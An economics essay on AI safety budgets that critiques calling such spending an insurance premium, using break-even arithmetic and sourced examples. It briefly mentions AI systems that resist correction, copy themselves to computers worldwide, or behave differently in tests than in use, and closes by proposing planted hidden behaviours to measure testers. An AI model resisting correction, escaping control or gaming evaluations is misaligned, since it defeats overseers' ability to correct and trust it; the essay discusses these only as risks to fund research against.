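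The speed of spending matters too, although only the total counts in Jones's equation. Jones doesn't say exactly what the money would pay for. A newspaper column, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, suggests scientists, lawyers, diplomats and computing power. At $1 million a year each, $300 billion would pay for 300,000 researchers. It takes years to train that many, and if they were hired faster, most of the extra money would probably go to higher salaries for people who already do the work. A budget that grew steadily might therefore achieve nearly as much for far less money.

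Computing power is easier to buy than expertise, but it comes from a limited stock. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips between serving customers, building better models and making models safer. The starting shares of 45%, 50% and 5% are assumed for the scenario rather than measured. If the company moves chips from customers to safety, people lose services now. If it moves chips from building better models, this delays both those models and the time when the chips used to build them are free to serve customers.

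In Gan's baseline, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month burst of progress, and the company uses the extra safety computing early. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. If those figures were roughly right, the benefit would be very large for so small a sacrifice. Gan acknowledges that they rest on judgements about risk and about how quickly safety research produces results, so they illustrate the trade-off, but a government can't use them to estimate how large the benefit would be.

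Slowing AI would also delay any benefits it brings. In a 2024 paper, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. With logarithmic utility, they should accept 33%. More risk-averse people should accept 2% or less, because they gain little from extra consumption when they are already rich. But if the AI also halved death rates, even the most risk-averse people in his example should accept about 25%, since dying of cancer is no better than dying because of AI. If a safety programme delayed cures, some people would die waiting for them, and the break-even test would have to subtract those deaths from the lives the programme was expected to save.

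Lashkari doubts that anyone can, in practice, separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development. He also notes that AI investment was about 1% of American GDP, so Jones's baseline would have the country spend many times more on making AI safe than on building it. Spending that much could be reasonable if the danger is large enough, but building less AI would probably be cheaper.

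### What people actually spend

The best-known estimate of worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who added up entries in grant databases. DT Next, reprinting a New York Times column from 2025, puts his figure at a little over $100 million for 2024, about 0.03% of the $300 billion that Jones thought justified. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts research on the dangers of advanced AI, such as extinction, and leaves out most work on bias or ordinary reliability. It also cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

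Spending has grown quickly since. According to footnotes in *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in grants in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. The footnotes extrapolate from the first half of 2026 to a rate of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic, a funder, plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The three 2026 figures add up to a little under $500 million, but this total mixes plans with extrapolation, may include money for other causes, and omits other large funders.

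It also omits the AI companies, and there seems to be no reliable total that includes them. Their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it later disbanded the team responsible. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and its own use, so its accounts are unlikely to show how much goes to safety.

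Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The break-even test supports this more strongly than his model does. Spending $500 million a year costs about $1.50 per American. A year of that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.5 in ten million, even if the United States pays the whole bill and counts only American lives.

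## AI safety spending as an insurance premium

Some people who want larger AI safety budgets describe the spending as insurance. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh says this kind of insurance is valuable even though people must pay for it immediately and may never see its benefits. He adds that people insure against car accidents, burglary and death, but their societies "still rely too heavily on luck" when facing dangers to the whole species.

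Most AI safety research is self-protection, because it aims to make a catastrophe less likely and pays nobody if one happens. Calling it insurance is harmless if the word only reminds people to prepare for unlikely events. But an insurer can calculate a real premium, and the premium buys a contract that protects the person who pays. Anyone who assumes the same of a research budget may spend the wrong amount or fail to notice that the money is achieving nothing.

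### Where the comparison comes from

Climate economists used the comparison years ago. Weitzman (2010), in *Climate change*, presented climate policy as insurance for a warming planet, and the environmental magazine Grist quotes him calling it "buying insurance for the planet against extreme outcomes".

Two years later, Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, estimated how much this insurance might reduce the risk. He compared ceilings on greenhouse gas concentrations, measured in parts per million of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The pre-industrial level was 280. If concentrations settle at 700, the chance that the world eventually warms by 6°C or more is about 14% or 15% under each of the three probability distributions he tried. If they settle at 500, the chance is between 0.2% and 4%. Depending on the distribution, the stricter ceiling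 lowers the risk by 11 to 14 percentage points. Weitzman concedes in a footnote that this isn't quite insurance in the traditional sense, because it prevents the catastrophe and doesn't compensate for the damage afterwards.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *On Buying Insurance, and Ignoring Cost-Benefit Analysis* makes the same concession, joking that no intergalactic insurer exists to lend us a spare planet while ours is being repaired. It says countries must therefore "self-insure" by cutting emissions, much as a homeowner might fireproof a house. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, cutting emissions is partly self-insurance, because it limits the damage from warming, and partly self-protection, because it makes the worst warming less likely.

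Other people reason this way without using the word "insurance". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, asks whether the world should have a "plan B" for AI even if a catastrophe is improbable, and his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* suggests new public laboratories. When Britain set up an institute to test AI models in 2023, the government promised the public "peace of mind" in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

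The insurance analogy can go wrong when the value people place on staying alive is treated as a sum an insurer would pay. Jones uses that value to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. The investment newsletter Klement on Investing, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, explains this as something that a government or an insurance company should be willing to pay. A government might, but a life insurer that had sold the person a $500,000 policy would pay no more than $5,000, the amount it would save on average.

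### The size of the premium

The astronomer Martin Rees once used the premium to set a budget. Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, says that calculating an insurance premium "in the usual way, by multiplying probability by consequences" justifies spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. That multiplication gives the fair premium, p × L. But a buyer who pays the fair premium gets compensation for the entire loss, whereas a prevention programme usually removes only part of the probability. If the programme lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, it is worth

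(p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% probability and would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The fair premium is $2 trillion. A programme that cuts the probability to 1.9% is worth $100 billion, a twentieth of the premium, before allowing for risk aversion.

The difference matters most when a government decides where to stop. In the table, a research programme has four stages that cost $40 billion each, and each stage achieves less than the one before.

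| Stage | Probability of catastrophe afterwards | What the stage is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90% | $100 billion |
| 2 | 1.85% | $50 billion |
| 3 | 1.83% | $20 billion |
| 4 | 1.82% | $10 billion |

The whole programme costs $160 billion and is worth $180 billion, a net gain of $20 billion. Stopping after the second stage would raise the net gain to $70 billion, because the last two stages cost $80 billion and are worth only $30 billion. An official who compared the cost with the $2 trillion premium would approve all four stages, and could approve 46 more that did nothing, because the total cost would still not exceed the premium.

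Ranking dangers by premium can also put them in the wrong order of priority. Suppose one catastrophe has a 2% probability and nobody knows how to prevent it, while another has a 0.1% probability that a $1 billion programme would halve. If each would cost $100 trillion, the fair premium is $2 trillion for the first and $100 billion for the second. Yet money spent trying to prevent the first would be wasted, while the programme against the second would reduce expected losses by $50 billion.

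Rees's shortcut is less misleading for asteroids, because people could plausibly remove most of that risk. Astronomers can track the objects that might hit the Earth, and he notes that changing an asteroid's speed by a millimetre per second a few years ahead would make it miss. A programme that removed nearly all the danger would be worth nearly the whole premium. It would be much harder to argue that AI safety research can remove nearly all the danger from AI.

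Growiec and Prettner take a similar shortcut with a more sophisticated model. They assume a 1% chance that an advanced AI's goals conflict with human survival from the start and a 1% chance that it later resists correction. A planner would still pay at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid the existential risk, which is why they call the present underinvestment "colossal". But the planner would pay that much only to remove the entire risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth roughly a hundredth as much, or 0.1% of consumption. That is still tens of billions of dollars a year, so their conclusion may well be right, but the 10% figure alone doesn't establish it.

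Comparing AI safety budgets with the trillions of dollars that people spend on ordinary insurance is also misleading, because a trillion dollars of research uses up far more of the world's resources than a trillion dollars of premiums. Most premiums return to customers as claims, so the world gives up only what insurers use in staff, offices and capital. Research takes the time of scientists and engineers who could have done something else.

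No one can look up the premium in a market either. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* observes that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price AI threats, because there is so little evidence. Any estimate of p times L for AI rests on guesses for both p and L.

### Paying for research that may fail

People who fund AI safety research have no contract that guarantees them a benefit, whereas a policyholder whose house burns down can sue an insurer that refuses to pay. The researchers may find nothing useful, and developers may ignore what they find.

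The chance that safety spending will fail is less of an objection than it seems. Compare a programme that is certain to cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% with one that has a 10% chance of cutting it to 1% and otherwise does nothing. The second will probably fail, but on average it also leaves the probability at 1.9%. Expected utility depends only on that average, so both programmes are worth the same $100 billion, and even someone very averse to risk has no reason to prefer the first. Funders only need to account for the chance of failure, which they ignore if they treat the whole premium as the budget.

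The chance of failure does affect how funders should divide their money. Suppose they can back ten projects like the second one, and a single success would be enough to cut the risk to 1%. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and together they are worth about $650 billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that an AI system behaves the same way in a test as in use, they may all succeed or fail together, and the ten would then be worth no more than one of them, or $100 billion. Funders can reduce this risk by spreading their money over approaches that don't share a weakness, just as an insurer can limit its hurricane losses by not selling too many policies in Florida.

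### Who is protected

A fire policy covers only the household that pays for it, so every household has a reason to pay. The World Economic Forum's *Would we benefit from climate insurance?* (2015) describes climate policy as "a life insurance policy for your whole neighborhood". This is a better comparison than fire insurance, but it is unclear who would pay for a policy that covers everyone.

The first stage of the programme above costs $40 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. If countries would bear losses from a catastrophe in proportion to their output, the stage is worth $25 billion to a country with a quarter of the world's output and $3 billion to one with 3%. Neither would pay for it alone, although countries as a whole would gain. An AI company worth $1 trillion would gain $1 billion. Each country or company would get the same protection if others paid.

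Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good, and says prevention is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. In his account, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with the stock of defences. Companies can sell capabilities, but much of the benefit of a defence goes to rivals and to people not yet born, so markets are better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". Trout sees the same pattern among AI developers. He criticises safety evaluations that appeared only after the models had been released, and sums up the developers' approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

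Actual budgets don't quite fit the prediction that the countries with the most at stake will pay the most. According to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while the equivalent American agency gets $10 million. The American economy is roughly eight times as large. These agencies are only part of each country's effort, and Britain, which has few leading developers of its own, may also be paying for influence over foreign ones.

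Companies also sometimes pay for protection that covers everyone. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with £100 million of public money. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million. Leigh's theory predicts a smaller contribution. But "up to" sets no minimum, and both companies have an interest in the goodwill of a government that is deciding how to regulate them. The laboratory will also develop treatments for new pathogens, which is self-insurance because it would limit the damage from a pandemic.

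Supporters of safety spending can reply that free-riding is the usual reason for a government to pay for something, as it does for an army. That is a good argument for public money and for international agreements on who contributes. It also shows a weakness in comparing safety spending to an insurance premium. A country that spends generously on AI safety is still at risk if developers elsewhere keep building dangerous systems, whereas householders who have paid their premiums are covered whatever their neighbours do.

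### No claims to learn from

An insurer can find out fairly quickly whether a precaution works. Suppose it covers 300,000 houses, one house in 300 normally has a fire each year, and half the houses have new wiring that is supposed to halve the risk. If the wiring works, the insurer will see about 250 fires a year in the rewired houses and about 500 in the others. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

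Governments cannot test AI safety research by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% per decade, and a safety programme is equally likely to halve that chance or do nothing. After ten years without a catastrophe, officials should raise their confidence that the programme works from 50% to 50.25%. After a hundred years without one, they should be 52.5% confident. If a catastrophe happened and they survived it, their confidence should fall only to 33%, because a catastrophe could happen even if the programme worked.

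Leigh explains that when a government prevents a disaster, it has nothing to show voters, so politicians prefer visible rescues to prevention. The absence of a disaster also protects bad programmes, because a ministry that wasted its entire safety budget could still claim credit for the years without one.

Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* reports that airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent around 5,000 deaths. That is $1.2 million for each life saved, clearly a bargain if the government values a life at $10 million. The newsletter then applies Jones's framework to AI, and discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, although he wrote the papers it uses before he moved. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the airbag figure comes from a country where people crash cars every day, and there is no equivalent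 number for AI safety.

Insurers also have a financial reason to look for such numbers, whereas no official loses money when a safety grant achieves nothing. The Institute for Law & AI points out that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains directly from any further fall in the risk, which is why car insurers pay for research on better headlights.

Safety researchers can partly make up for the lack of claims data by testing. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, so that they could identify dangerous appliances before they caused fires. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of AI agents in place of claims data, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's for aviation. Test results and incident records could show within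 a year or two whether a safety technique makes agents misbehave less often, and officials could stop paying for techniques that fail even these small tests.

The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would give better advance estimates of L, the size of the loss, but it would not show how much a research programme lowers p, which matters most for setting a safety budget.

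### Feeling covered

Insurance can create moral hazard, but the insurer still pays for the loss. If people are careless because they wrongly think they are insured, nobody pays for their losses, so their carelessness is a mistake. Describing AI safety spending as buying "peace of mind" encourages this mistake. Britain's institute tests AI models but has no fund to compensate victims if its tests miss something.

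Building slightly more models can easily cancel out a small improvement in safety. Suppose that research lowers the chance that each new model causes a catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%. If reassured governments and companies then allow twenty models instead of nineteen, the total risk will be almost exactly what it would have been without the research.

Better brakes let people drive faster. Similarly, if AI cures diseases, people may reasonably use part of an improvement in AI safety to develop it faster. This stops being reasonable if they overestimate the improvement, or if the people who gain from the extra speed are not the ones in danger.

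The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) accepts that AI is an existential threat, but argues that under certain assumptions safety measures are "actively dangerous". If every AI system eventually fails, and safety measures delay the failure until the system is more powerful, the eventual harm is greater. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every system fails. If research can prevent some failures altogether, safety measures don't necessarily make things worse. The paper offers its argument mainly to make readers re-examine their assumptions, and discusses several ways to resist it. It also quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that safety and general ability are often hard to separate, so safety researchers must be careful not to make AI more dangerous by making it more capable.

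The usual reply is that companies in several countries will keep building more powerful systems whether or not anybody works on safety, so giving up safety research would remove a protection and do little to slow them down. That may be right for the companies, which have strong commercial reasons to hurry, but it is less convincing for governments. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British government said in October 2026 that it would realise the economic opportunities of AI only if the country was resilient to the new threats. It wants safety partly so that the country can use more AI. The same budget gives an extra £120 million to the institute and, according to LBC, another £120 million to British AI companies and contracts for using AI in areas such as the health service. This spending is not reckless, because hospital software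 is not the kind of AI that might end the world. But a government that funds safety in order to have more AI needs to count both the added protection and the effect of the additional AI.

### What survives of the comparison

AI safety spending resembles an insurance premium in two ways. First, it can be wise to accept a sure expense now to guard against something that will probably never happen. Fire insurance isn't a waste of money just because the house doesn't burn down, and a decade without an AI catastrophe likewise wouldn't show that safety spending was wasted. Second, the money has to be spent before the disaster. Weitzman argues that the difficulty of reversing climate damage weakens the case for waiting to see how bad it becomes. About 70% of the rise in carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level would remain a century after all emissions stopped. The spread of an AI system that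 has copied itself to computers around the world may be just as hard to reverse.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a similar principle, "big bang, low bar", against journalists who dismiss the existential risk from AI as hypothetical. Under this principle, the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't settle how much to spend, because a terrible danger that nobody can reduce deserves little spending beyond research into how to reduce it.

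The comparison with insurance also holds in that people may reasonably pay more than the expected loss. A Cato Institute article on the price of carbon emissions explains that the price of fire insurance depends on the damage that fires do and on interest rates, but not on anyone's risk aversion. Nobody can spread the risk of a climate catastrophe or credibly promise to compensate future generations for one, so avoiding it is worth an extra amount that depends on how much society dislikes risk. The same applies to an AI catastrophe that people survive. The person with logarithmic utility in the earlier section on self-protection valued avoiding a loss of 50, half their wealth, at 69. If a worldwide catastrophe halved everybody's wealth, a programme that saved $100 billion on average might therefore be worth nearly $140 billion. The extra applies only to the part of the risk that the programme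 removes, so it doesn't justify paying the whole premium.

The Center for Progressive Reform would go further and base policy on the credible worst case instead of the average. Even then, the spending has to improve the worst case. There is good reason to think climate spending would, because lower emissions mean less warming. There are also estimates of its cost, such as about 1.5% of GDP a year for a rapid move to clean energy. For AI, there are no estimates of how much spending would improve the worst case or what that would cost.

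The defenders' best reply is that they don't need precise numbers, because spending $500 million a year breaks even if it lowers the risk by only about 1.5 in ten million. Many people will readily believe that several hundred capable researchers achieve at least that. But no evidence could distinguish a reduction that small from none at all, or from a slight increase. So the reply is most convincing for small budgets and for research with no obvious way to backfire. It can't justify spending 1% of GDP, which would need to reduce the risk by hundreds of times more to break even.

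*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* compares AI safety spending with military spending, which governments also can't test by experiment. The comparison is fair to a point, since no one can count the wars that an army has deterred. A footnote states the assumption behind it, that an extra dollar reduces the two kinds of risk by a similar amount. This might be true, or even too cautious, because armies are already large, while AI safety is a small field whose best ideas may still lack funding. But the case for spending more on AI safety depends on how much risk an extra dollar removes, which the letter assumes rather than shows.

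### What a safety budget would have to show

The state fee that Trout proposes is the closest thing in AI policy to a real premium, because a developer would pay more for a riskier system. A research budget needs a different description, and Weitzman's climate paper is a good model. He reports the probability of extreme warming at each ceiling, so a reader can see how much a stricter ceiling would reduce that probability and how much the estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Gan similarly states the benefit of extra computing for AI safety as a fall in the probability of catastrophe.

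Britain's extra £120 million shows what this would involve. If officials counted only the country's 69 million people and valued each life at £2 million, extinction would cost £138 trillion. If they put the risk at 1%, the fair premium would be about £1.4 trillion, nearly half of what Britain produces in a year. That premium doesn't help them judge a £120 million grant, which would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by a little under one in a million.

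Officials can't measure a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, but they can break it into steps. They might estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that, over the next ten years, a company will release a model that ends humanity and that a good test would have shown to be dangerous. To be justified, the £120 million must add about nine percentage points to the chance that testers find the danger and the company holds the model back.

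The 1 in 100,000 is still a guess, and a careful budget would give a range. The nine points are easier to check. Researchers can train models with hidden dangerous behaviours and count how many of those behaviours the testers find before and after the new money arrives. Ministers can look at whether companies delayed releases when the institute warned them, and whether they released other models sooner because the institute had passed them. If the testers went from finding 50% of the planted behaviours to 52% after two years, the programme would be failing its own test, and the Treasury could move the money to something else.
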